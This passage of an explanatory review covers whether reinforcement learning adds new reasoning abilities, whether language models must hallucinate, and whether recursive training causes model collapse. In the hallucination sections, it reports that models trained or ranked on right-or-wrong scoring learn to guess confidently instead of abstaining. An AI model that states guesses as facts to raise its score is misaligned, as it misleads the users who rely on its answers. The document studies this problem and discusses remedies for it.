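This decline can't come from pure reweighting of the base model's answers, though people often cite it as proof that reinforcement learning does nothing more. Wu and colleagues prove that if training multiplied the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor, as the formula for the optimum does, the success rate on that problem, and therefore pass@k for every k, could only rise or stay level. Models whose pass@k falls have therefore not reached the optimum that the ceiling argument describes. A likely reason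 is that the network uses the same weights for all problems, so an update that makes one solution more common can make a rare solution to another problem even rarer.

### Prolonged training

Nvidia researchers published the best-known counter-evidence in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time on maths, logic puzzles and other tasks. They also periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent version of the model in training, which let the trained model move further from its starting point. They reported that long training expands what a model can solve.

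Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, gave the ProRL models and their starting model up to 8,192 tries at each of 3,404 benchmark questions. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance alone would produce some gains and some losses, since a model that solves a question once in 8,192 tries on average has only a 63% chance of solving it within that many tries. But if the two models were equally able, the gains and losses should be about equal in number.

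The totals hide large differences between tasks, as a separate set of puzzles shows.

| Puzzle | One try (start → ProRL) | Many tries (start → ProRL) |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard | 12% → 96% | 100% → 100% (2,048 tries) |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% → 88% | 90% → 100% (4,096 tries) |
| Moving boxes | 2% → 10% | 35% → 49% (16,384 tries) |
| Counting legs | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% (1,024 tries) |
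| Family relationships | 14% → 84% | 100% → 88% (1,024 tries) |

In the second row, ProRL solved every puzzle within eight tries. The starting model had solved 90% after 4,096 tries and was still improving, so it might have solved them all with enough tries. The gain can therefore be called sharpening, but in practice it is close to a new ability because the starting model would take so much longer to reach the answers.

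Some of the apparent gains on such puzzles also come from formatting. The starting model often wrote a correct answer in a form that the checker rejected, such as a fraction in the wrong notation, whereas ProRL had been trained on these puzzles and had learned the accepted format. Wu and colleagues made the checker more lenient before comparing the models, but they still list better formatting as a possible source of the remaining gains.

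### Training past the useful point

Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the decline in pass@k at large k to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model's true success rate on a problem is about one in eight, its pass@256 is already practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it keeps narrowing the range of answers the model gives. Most updates in ordinary training are on such problems. In their experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, continuing from the 5th pass through the training problems to the 20th raised accuracy on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

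The point is a little weaker for rarely solved problems. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 4% chance of being solved at least once in eight attempts. Its pass@256 is only 72%, so training on it can still help.

They then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. There were no successes to reward, but wrong answers in this set-up earn a reward of −1, so training makes the failed approaches less likely and, presumably, others more likely. They also followed individual problems through ordinary training. A fair number that the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable early on, while a larger number stopped being solvable.

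This is the strongest evidence in the dispute over pass@k because it shows gains and losses in the same training run. An overall decline at large k therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports a compatible result in one family of models, where most of the advantage of its modified training method came from preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model could sometimes solve.

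Pass@k is a good measure of what a model can solve within a given number of attempts, which matters when a checker can pick out a correct answer. It can't show that a problem is out of reach, because after 8,192 failures the true success rate could still be as high as one in 2,700 at the usual 95% confidence level. It is also a poor test of whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems when the base model already solves nearly all the problems in the benchmark, as on MATH500, where ProRL's starting model reached 99.6%.

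### New combinations of old skills

Another weakness of real benchmarks is that nobody knows exactly what the base model saw in pretraining, so several groups built artificial tasks. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used invented functions that transform strings of letters. The model first learned the single functions by text prediction. Reinforcement learning on single functions made it better at those but not at applying one function to the output of another. When the training tasks included even simple combinations, the model learned to handle more complex ones too. This ability carried over to a different kind of task if the model already had the basic skills for it. Yuan and colleagues argue that the pessimistic reading of pass@k holds only for tasks where the base model already does well.

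*Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar effect on ordinary maths problems by training models on chained pairs, in which the second problem needed the answer to the first. On chains of three, the smallest model scored 69% after training on pairs, compared with 40% after training on single problems. The largest scored 78%, compared with 58%. In Park, Kaur and Arora's *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models that learned to combine given numbers into a target number also succeeded with more numbers than they had trained on and with expression structures they had not seen. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026) argues for the claim in its title using an artificial grammar, which let the researchers know exactly what pretraining had contained.

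Other experiments found no such effect. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained separately on two maths skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues, whose model also needed combined tasks in training. *Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with their result. It used reinforcement learning to train models on chains of three to five algebra problems. Although the models had each of the individual skills they needed, they improved only if the earlier supervised examples had included chains of two. One plausible explanation is that a model that starts with chains of three may never complete one, and so never earns a reward. A developer can avoid that by starting with easier combinations.

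*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how sharpening alone can make new problems solvable. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of solving the problem is about one in a million, so ordinary training would almost never reward the model. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the chance rises to 12%, and the model can start learning from the long problem directly without having learned any new individual steps. The practical ceiling argument therefore fails in general, because training on easier problems changes the odds on harder ones.

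How far reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model depends on the task. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a consensus that it mostly sharpens selection on tasks where the base model already succeeds, and may unlock new behaviour on tasks near the edge of the model's competence. Evidence from inside the networks is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and present at the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training had not reshaped how models internally represent arithmetic errors. Both findings can be true because the two papers measured different things.

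### Learning by imitation how to keep learning

In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a narrower argument about imitation. He accepts that a model can imitate what a person knows today, or would know after a month of studying a familiar subject. But he denies that a model can learn by imitation how to keep learning, as a person can over years of building a new field.

Byrnes's main example is a transformer trained to predict the moves of another program as that program learns the video game Breakout from scratch. The program improves because an algorithm changes its weights after each batch of experience, whereas the transformer's weights are frozen once its training ends. Byrnes expects the transformer to play roughly as well as the program it imitated, but not to keep improving over the next ten million moves until it finds strategies that weren't in its training data.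 To do that, it would have to reproduce, within its temporary internal activity, what millions of weight changes would have done to a different network. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this because it could consider every possible algorithm, including the one the program used, but a transformer can only converge on whichever transformer comes closest. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where millions of steps of learning lead is to run them, which is no longer imitation.

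He also distinguishes new knowledge from new information. A longer context window or a database helps a model keep track of facts, but he doubts that either can replace years of growing expertise. He proposes an experiment, which nobody has run, where a model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed and then given linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that the model couldn't build on them, because each idea depends on others it doesn't have, and it must make sense of them afresh for every token it writes.

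Byrnes says he isn't claiming that language models are stupid or that they can't reach superintelligence. He takes no position on how much of a leading model's ability comes from imitation. His argument also leaves open whether a system that repeatedly retrains a model on new data could keep learning, since the learning would then come from the retraining. In the discussion that followed, he went further and said he doubts that such a closed loop would produce useful new concepts. He also said that reinforcement learning can't teach a model with frozen weights to keep learning.

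The longest exchange was about written notes. One commenter argued that a model can write down an insight that later steps can use immediately, which removes the limit on how many sequential steps of thought it can take, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write such explanations well. Byrnes replied that the notes are just more textbook material. The commenter still thought it hard to rule out every way this might work, and added that automating AI research may not require concepts as new as linear algebra once was.

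Others accepted the conclusion but blamed the architecture. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in one pass it can carry out only about that many successive steps of learning, however it was trained. A network that carries a large internal state from one step to the next wouldn't have this limit. Byrnes agreed in principle but doubts that anyone could train such a network to do this at a useful scale. One commenter offered a toy example, a small recurrent network trained to imitate an algorithm that learns which of several slot machines pays best. Its training runs lasted 50 steps, and it kept learning up to step 100. That is a counterexample to the claim in its most general form, but choosing a slot machine is a much simpler task than founding a science.

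Byrnes proposed a better test, which is to stop recording the teacher before it has finished improving and see whether the imitator goes on to perform better than the teacher did in any of the recordings. He had found no published experiment in which this happened. A commenter who thought one graph showed it later admitted to misreading the graph.

His argument depends on the weights staying frozen, and developers control whether they do. Another commenter pointed out that a chatbot, viewed as a product over several years, does learn from its failures, because each new version is trained on what happened to the previous one.

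### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...". In December an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. The model constructed an operator that doesn't. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes the five-page paper and the formal version that passed computer proof checkers.

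Nobody had solved these problems, so the models had no human solution to copy. The results refute the claim that a model first trained on human text can't go beyond what people have found. They also make it hard to argue that current methods only refine known answers.

These results don't show which stage of training was responsible. The models had learned from a huge mathematical literature, and imitation alone can sometimes combine facts that no single author knew. Reinforcement learning may have made long chains of reasoning reliable enough to finish. The number of attempts and the tools available during the search could matter too, though luck and many attempts alone are unlikely to explain the results. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026) that another 2026 result, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra,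 was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. To separate the effects of the training stages, a laboratory would have to give the same problem, tools and number of attempts to versions of the model saved before and after reinforcement learning.

The results are a weaker test of Byrnes's claim because his prediction concerns fields whose basic concepts are missing from the training text. Mathematicians had stated both problems decades earlier, using concepts that the text explains many times.

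## Must language models hallucinate?

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible but false statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

People often call hallucinations inevitable, and three arguments seem to support this claim. The first applies to a model trained only to predict text, the second to any computer program, and the third to a model whose developers want it to do well on tests.

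### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, imagined ideal training data in which every document is true and contains at most one fact. The facts are arbitrary, so no one can work them out from a rule. Their example is a post about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. A model that has learned how such posts read can write endless plausible ones, nearly all of them false.

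Kalai and Vempala's theorem is about calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. To define calibration for a model that writes text, Kalai and Vempala group statements by the probability the model gives them. If the model gives each statement in a group a probability of one in a million, then each should account, on average, for about one in a million statements in real text.

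With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. The theorem also assumes that no unseen fact is far more likely than the others.

M matters because of a statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, M estimates how much of real text consists of facts missing from the training data. A calibrated model can't put all its probability on the facts in its training data, because they make up only part of real text. It has to give the rest of its probability to other statements, and it can't distinguish the few true ones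 from the many false ones.

Suppose 200,000 of a million lunch posts report a lunch mentioned nowhere else, and there are a million possible false lunches for every true one. The bound for a perfectly calibrated model is then 20% − 0.03% − 0.7%, or about 19.3%. If the miscalibration is 15 percentage points, the bound falls to 4.3%.

This version of the bound is useless for birthdays. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so the third term alone subtracts 82 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues later proved a version for questions with a single right answer. In that version the third term is only 2/364, or about half a percentage point, but the term for the amount of data is larger. If 20% of 100 million training examples are birthdays that appear once, a calibrated model gets at least about 18% wrong.

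The later version also allows the training text to contain "I don't know". This doesn't solve the problem, because such text shows which questions its writers couldn't answer, while the model needs to learn which questions it can't answer correctly itself.

Kalai and colleagues also cover errors unrelated to rare facts, by relating the falsehoods a model writes to its mistakes in judging whether statements are true. They take a mixture in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and count the model as accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. A calibrated model writes falsehoods at least about twice as often as it misjudges statements in the mixture, provided that falsehoods far outnumber truths. If it misjudges 10%, at least about 20% of what it writes is false. DeepSeek-V3 made an error unrelated to rare facts when it answered "2"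 or "3" to the question of how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts reliably. A better model can remove errors of that kind, but no model can work out a birthday that its data don't contain.

A perfect predictor of error-free text would never write a falsehood, so hallucination isn't the optimum here, unlike flattery in the argument about approval training. But learning to predict perfectly would take a prohibitive amount of text, and the errors come from predicting well with limited data.

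Calibration is a realistic assumption for base models. If a model gave its more likely statements too much total probability, scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss, so training tends to remove the discrepancy. OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test, but less so after reinforcement learning.

Kalai and Vempala warn that their result doesn't mean hallucination is inevitable, since later training can reduce it by giving up some calibration. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, deliberately made a model concentrate its probability on facts it had learned well, and it hallucinated less. The theorem also gives no reason for a model to hallucinate about things that appear often in its training text, such as the titles of published articles. Models have invented many such titles, so those errors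 need another explanation, perhaps that the network is too small to store everything.

### Questions that no program gets right

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a much more general claim. It defines hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a "ground truth" function that gives the right output for every input. Both the model and the function must be computable, meaning a program could carry them out. Results from learning theory show that no language model can learn every computable function, so each model must give wrong outputs for at least one of them.

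A simple version of such a proof lists the models and the questions in order. It defines the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves the stronger theorem that, for one fixed set of acceptable answers, every language model fails on infinitely many inputs, whatever its architecture or training data.

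These proofs count "I don't know" as a failure, just like an invented date. If it were an acceptable answer to every question, the theorem would be false, because a model that always gave it would never be wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly more useful system, which answers what it can with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It leaves most questions unanswered, as expected from Xu and colleagues' theorem, but if the database is correct, it never gives a false answer.

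A model that fails on infinitely many inputs can also fail rarely in practice. If it failed on every prompt longer than a billion words and on no others, no user would notice.

The database avoids falsehoods by answering only when it's certain. A chatbot that did the same would be of little use, since few interesting questions can be answered with certainty. If a chatbot answers whenever it is at least 90% sure, and its confidence is accurate, up to 10% of its answers will still be wrong. Developers can therefore choose how often a model states falsehoods, but a lower rate means fewer correct answers.

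### Tests with no credit for "I don't know"

Later training is supposed to remove the base model's inventions. Kalai and colleagues argue that this training often fails because of how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, so the model with the best expected score never abstains.

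Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric that may still put "I don't know" below an answer with some invented content. Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor one that makes more errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the paper that appeared in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

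This establishes what the tests reward, but not how that scoring affects trained models. The effect is direct when reinforcement learning uses right-or-wrong scoring as its reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that such a reward quickly drove abstention almost to zero. *KARL* (2026) reports the same result with this reward, along with a steady rise in accuracy.

Under GRPO, the algorithm Wei and colleagues used, right-or-wrong scoring either leaves the abstention rate unchanged or lowers it. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question, with two abstentions and six wrong answers. All eight score zero, which is also the group's average, so the model learns nothing from them. If one of the eight had been right, the abstentions would have scored below the average and become rarer.

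Benchmarks that nobody trains on can affect a model only indirectly. Developers use them to choose between data sets, methods and versions of a model, so a change that makes the model more cautious may seem to make it worse. Kalai and colleagues' argument here is plausible, but they haven't measured how much hallucination comes from this kind of selection.

### Stating what a mistake costs

Their remedy is to write a confidence threshold t into the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then has the expected score

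p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

An answer with 60% confidence earns an average of 0.6 points when mistakes carry no penalty, but loses an average of 0.6 points when the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty, for a confidence threshold of 0.75, as 2.) Changing the instructions and the scoring to match therefore makes abstaining better than guessing for such an answer. Similarly, changing the instructions to raters can reverse which reply earns the higher reward.

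Penalties for wrong answers are old, and several school and university entrance exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should tell the model the penalty, and that mainstream benchmarks should do this, not just specialist tests of hallucination. The same model can then do well under every penalty, whereas with a hidden penalty, a model that rarely guesses does well under one and a model that often guesses does well under another.

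This remedy is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which links hallucination to calibration, because the two involve different kinds of calibration. The remedy needs a model whose confidence in each possible answer matches how likely that answer is to be right, while the theorem is about the text the model writes. A model can have calibrated confidence and write only the answers above the threshold, so that its output no longer matches the distribution of the training text.

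Kalai and colleagues tested how finished models react to a stated threshold by giving the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score with the 3-point penalty means that less than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

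The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. When the question included no scoring rule, this reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question included the rule, the method beat the plain model at every penalty. At zero penalty, where the model must always answer, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

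The wording of an instruction to abstain can greatly change how often a model abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to abstain on multiple-choice questions when their confidence was below a threshold. With a prompt written for GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%.

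A model that abstains more isn't necessarily following the rule, because any mention of penalties might make it more cautious. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a test of open models, distinguishes the two by also asking each model how likely its answer is to be right, so that one can check whether it abstains when that likelihood is below the threshold.

### Training models to abstain

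Developers can also use the same scoring rule as a training reward, which, unlike an instruction, changes the model's weights. Wei and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. In the example with two abstentions and six wrong answers, the average reward is now −0.75. Abstentions score above that average, so training makes them more common. When some of the attempts at a question are right, abstentions usually become rarer. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, models trained with this reward still abstained at a meaningful rate, while those trained with right-or-wrong scoring did not. The algorithm was the same, so this is good evidence that the reward determines whether the model keeps guessing.

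The same three rewards led to a worse outcome in the *KARL* experiments. Early in training, abstention rose rapidly while accuracy fell, and models often ended up abstaining on every question.

A model that starts out weak can easily end up abstaining on every question. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on 15% of the questions and about an 8% chance on the rest, so that it is right 20% of the time overall. It gets an average reward of −0.6 if it answers everything, 0 if it answers nothing, and 0.12 if it answers only the 15% it usually gets right. Most of the improvement therefore comes from abstaining more, and only a little from learning when to abstain. Once the model abstains on every attempt, all attempts get the same reward, and GRPO has no differences to learn from. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) analyses this collapse, which can also disable the KL penalty, and proposes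 a repair. *KARL*'s own method adjusts the reward to what the model currently knows.

Developers can also vary the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with several models and data sets, including competition mathematics, and found that the size of the reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

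Longer answers need a different reward, because one reply may contain dozens of claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) penalized a response if anything in it was incorrect. The trained models hallucinated less. They learned to abstain on short questions and to admit uncertainty about particular details in longer texts. By contrast, training on an AI judge's general impression of quality increased hallucination in long answers.

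Abstaining loses some correct answers, however good the training. If a model has 60% confidence in its answers to 200 questions and a threshold of 75% makes it abstain on all of them, it avoids about 80 wrong answers and gives up about 120 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so it makes sense for drug doses but probably not for a pub quiz. The loss is greater if the model misjudges its own confidence, because it then withholds answers it should have given. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a reward of this kind provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its true chance of being right.

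### Hallucination rates from 4% to 59%

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often current models guess. Its AA-Omniscience test (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, without letting the model search. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't fully correct (wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions), not by the total number of answers.

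Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). The earlier report also gave these three models' net scores, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From these figures we can estimate what each of the three would have scored under other penalties for wrong answers, if its answers had stayed the same.

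| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 11% | 4% |
| Right answers, of all questions | about 65% | 58% | 48% |
| Wrong answers, of all questions | about 17% | about 5% | about 2% |
| Net score (a mistake costs 1) | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| Score if a mistake costs 3 | about 13 | about 44 | about 42 |
| Score if a mistake costs 9 | about −91 | about 16 | about 29 |

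Of the three models, Claude Opus 5.5 scores highest if mistakes carry no penalty, Gemini 4 Carbon if each mistake loses 1 or 3 points, and Gemini 4 Argon if each loses 9. Kalai and colleagues predict this trade-off when the penalty isn't stated. The models might have answered differently if the prompt had stated the penalty.

Such a wide spread is hard to reconcile with the idea that being a language model fixes how often a model makes things up. All four models were presumably first trained to predict text, so all faced the pressure that Kalai and Vempala describe. Yet Argon gave a wrong answer on only one in 25 of the questions it didn't answer correctly. More capable models don't always guess less, either. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 9 points higher than its predecessor GPT-6 Astra's.

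The spread doesn't show that hallucination can be eliminated, since even Argon's rate isn't zero and the test covers only short answers to a prompt that encourages abstaining. It doesn't refute the theorem about calibrated base models either, because the tested models are finished products. It also doesn't show what caused the difference, because the companies haven't published how they trained these models. Google may have rewarded abstention, changed its data, or trained its models to follow instructions about confidence more closely.

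It's also unclear how many more questions Argon would have gotten right if it had always answered. It left about half of the questions unanswered or only partly answered. If it had guessed right on a fifth of those, its accuracy would have matched Carbon's 58%. Running the test again with an instruction to always answer would show how many it can get right.

The rates also depend on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for the same model in September, on an older version of the test. The firm then removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so results from the two versions aren't comparable.

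Artificial Analysis has also adopted part of Kalai and colleagues' proposal. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10% of the score in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, and a low hallucination rate on the same test makes up 5%. With these weights, a model with Carbon's results gains from an extra guess only if the guess has more than about a 58% chance of being right. For a model with Claude Opus 5.5's results, the threshold is about 84%. Developers who want to rank highly now have a reason to train their models to abstain.

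## Must models trained on their own output collapse?

When a chatbot invents a fact, the invention can end up on a web page and then in the next model's training data. Many researchers have warned that this loop must eventually ruin the models, a failure they call model collapse. "Fixed point" has its strict mathematical meaning here because each model's output becomes the next model's input.

### Refitting a normal distribution

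The simplest version of the loop uses a normal distribution instead of a neural network. We draw n numbers from a normal distribution with variance σ², then fit a new normal distribution to them, using their mean and their average squared distance from that mean. We then draw n numbers from the fitted distribution, discard the old ones, and repeat.

The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. For any sample,

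average squared distance from sample mean = average squared distance from true mean − (sample mean − true mean)²

On average, the first term on the right is σ² and the second is σ²/n. Each round therefore multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n, and after t rounds

expected variance = σ² × (1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 10, about 12% of the variance is left after 20 rounds and 0.5% after 50. The process ends at a single point and stays there, because refitting identical numbers gives the same number.

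Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The expected variance then stays at σ², but the variance in any one run still goes to zero with probability one. With n = 10, a typical run keeps about 10% of its variance after 20 rounds, while a few runs with enormous variances keep the average at σ². Correcting the bias doesn't prevent this because the random errors multiply from round to round, and the loop keeps no data that could correct them.

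In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove that this corrected version collapses. They also consider data made up of distinct outcomes, such as words, where an outcome missing from one round's sample can never come back, so the loop ends with a single outcome repeated. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the rare events in the tails of the distribution, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variance.

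### Nine generations of a small language model

For their language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which gave an artificial data set as large as the original. The next model trained on that data set, and so on for nine generations. They repeated the experiment five times.

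Fine-tuning on real articles reduced the model's perplexity on real test articles from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. When later generations trained only on generated text, their perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

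The first model assigned high probability to more of the generated text, but there was also a growing tail of sequences that the first model would never have produced. A penalty on repeated phrases didn't help, and perplexity doubled.

The paper calls the process "inevitable", but its theorem assumes that each generation's data replace all earlier data. The paper's general description of the loop allows some original data to be kept, but the theorem sets that share to zero. The experiment with 10% of the original data already suggested that this assumption matters a great deal.

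The researchers generated text with beam search, which may also have made the decline steeper. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This makes the text less varied in every round, adding to the effect of the sampling error in the derivation.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* what happens if generated data join the earlier data instead of replacing them. They analysed linear regression, where a model estimates d coefficients from T noisy examples. Each fitted model then labels the same inputs again, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those labels. If the new labels replace the old ones, the error after n rounds is

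error = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

where σ² is the variance of the noise. If the labels accumulate, it is

error = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Under replacement, every round adds as much squared error as the first. Under accumulation, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much squared error. The total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's squared error. After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100 times the first model's under replacement and 1.63 times under accumulation.

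More data alone doesn't keep the error bounded. If each round discards the old data but generates a new batch as large as the accumulated pool would have been, the error still grows without limit, though only as fast as the logarithm of n.

In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) solved the normal-distribution loop for accumulating data. The expected variance no longer goes to zero but settles at

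σ² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

The table gives the share of the original variance that remains on average, using the estimate that divides by the number of samples.

| Samples per round | Replaced, 20 rounds | Replaced, 200 rounds | Accumulated, any number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | almost 0% | at least 84% |
| 100 | 82% | 13% | at least 98% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 82% | at least 99.8% |

In the last column, no new real data enter the loop, and the original sample's share of the pool shrinks toward zero. The original sample still prevents collapse because it determines the early estimates and each later batch has less influence than the one before.

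Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in neural networks. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. Loss on the original test stories rose for every model size under replacement but stayed level or fell under accumulation. The models generated text by random sampling, so beam search can't be the whole explanation for collapse, though loss under replacement rose faster when the researchers lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.3. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment tested the training loop but didn't test it on human text.

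A model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules gave similar results over eight rounds, although nearly all the damage under replacement came in the first round of generated data. The image experiment was less reassuring. Under replacement, a model trained on photographs of celebrities eventually produced a single face. Under accumulation, its error still rose slowly. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. Accumulation can therefore keep the average error low while rare features are lost.

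### How much real data keeps the loop stable?

In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) studied retraining on a mix of real and generated data. Each round uses the same real data plus λ generated examples for each real one, and discards older generated data. With unlimited samples, the best available model is a fixed point, because retraining it on a mixture of real data and its own output gives the same model back. This fixed point is the desired outcome, so the worry is that small errors will push the process away from it.

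They prove that a model that starts close enough to this point returns to it if

λ × (1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between the best available model and the real data, and L and α describe the shape of the training objective near the optimum. If the model family can match the data perfectly, ε is zero and the condition becomes λ < 1/2, or fewer than one generated example for every two real ones. At λ = 1/4, each round cuts a small error to about a third of its previous size or less.

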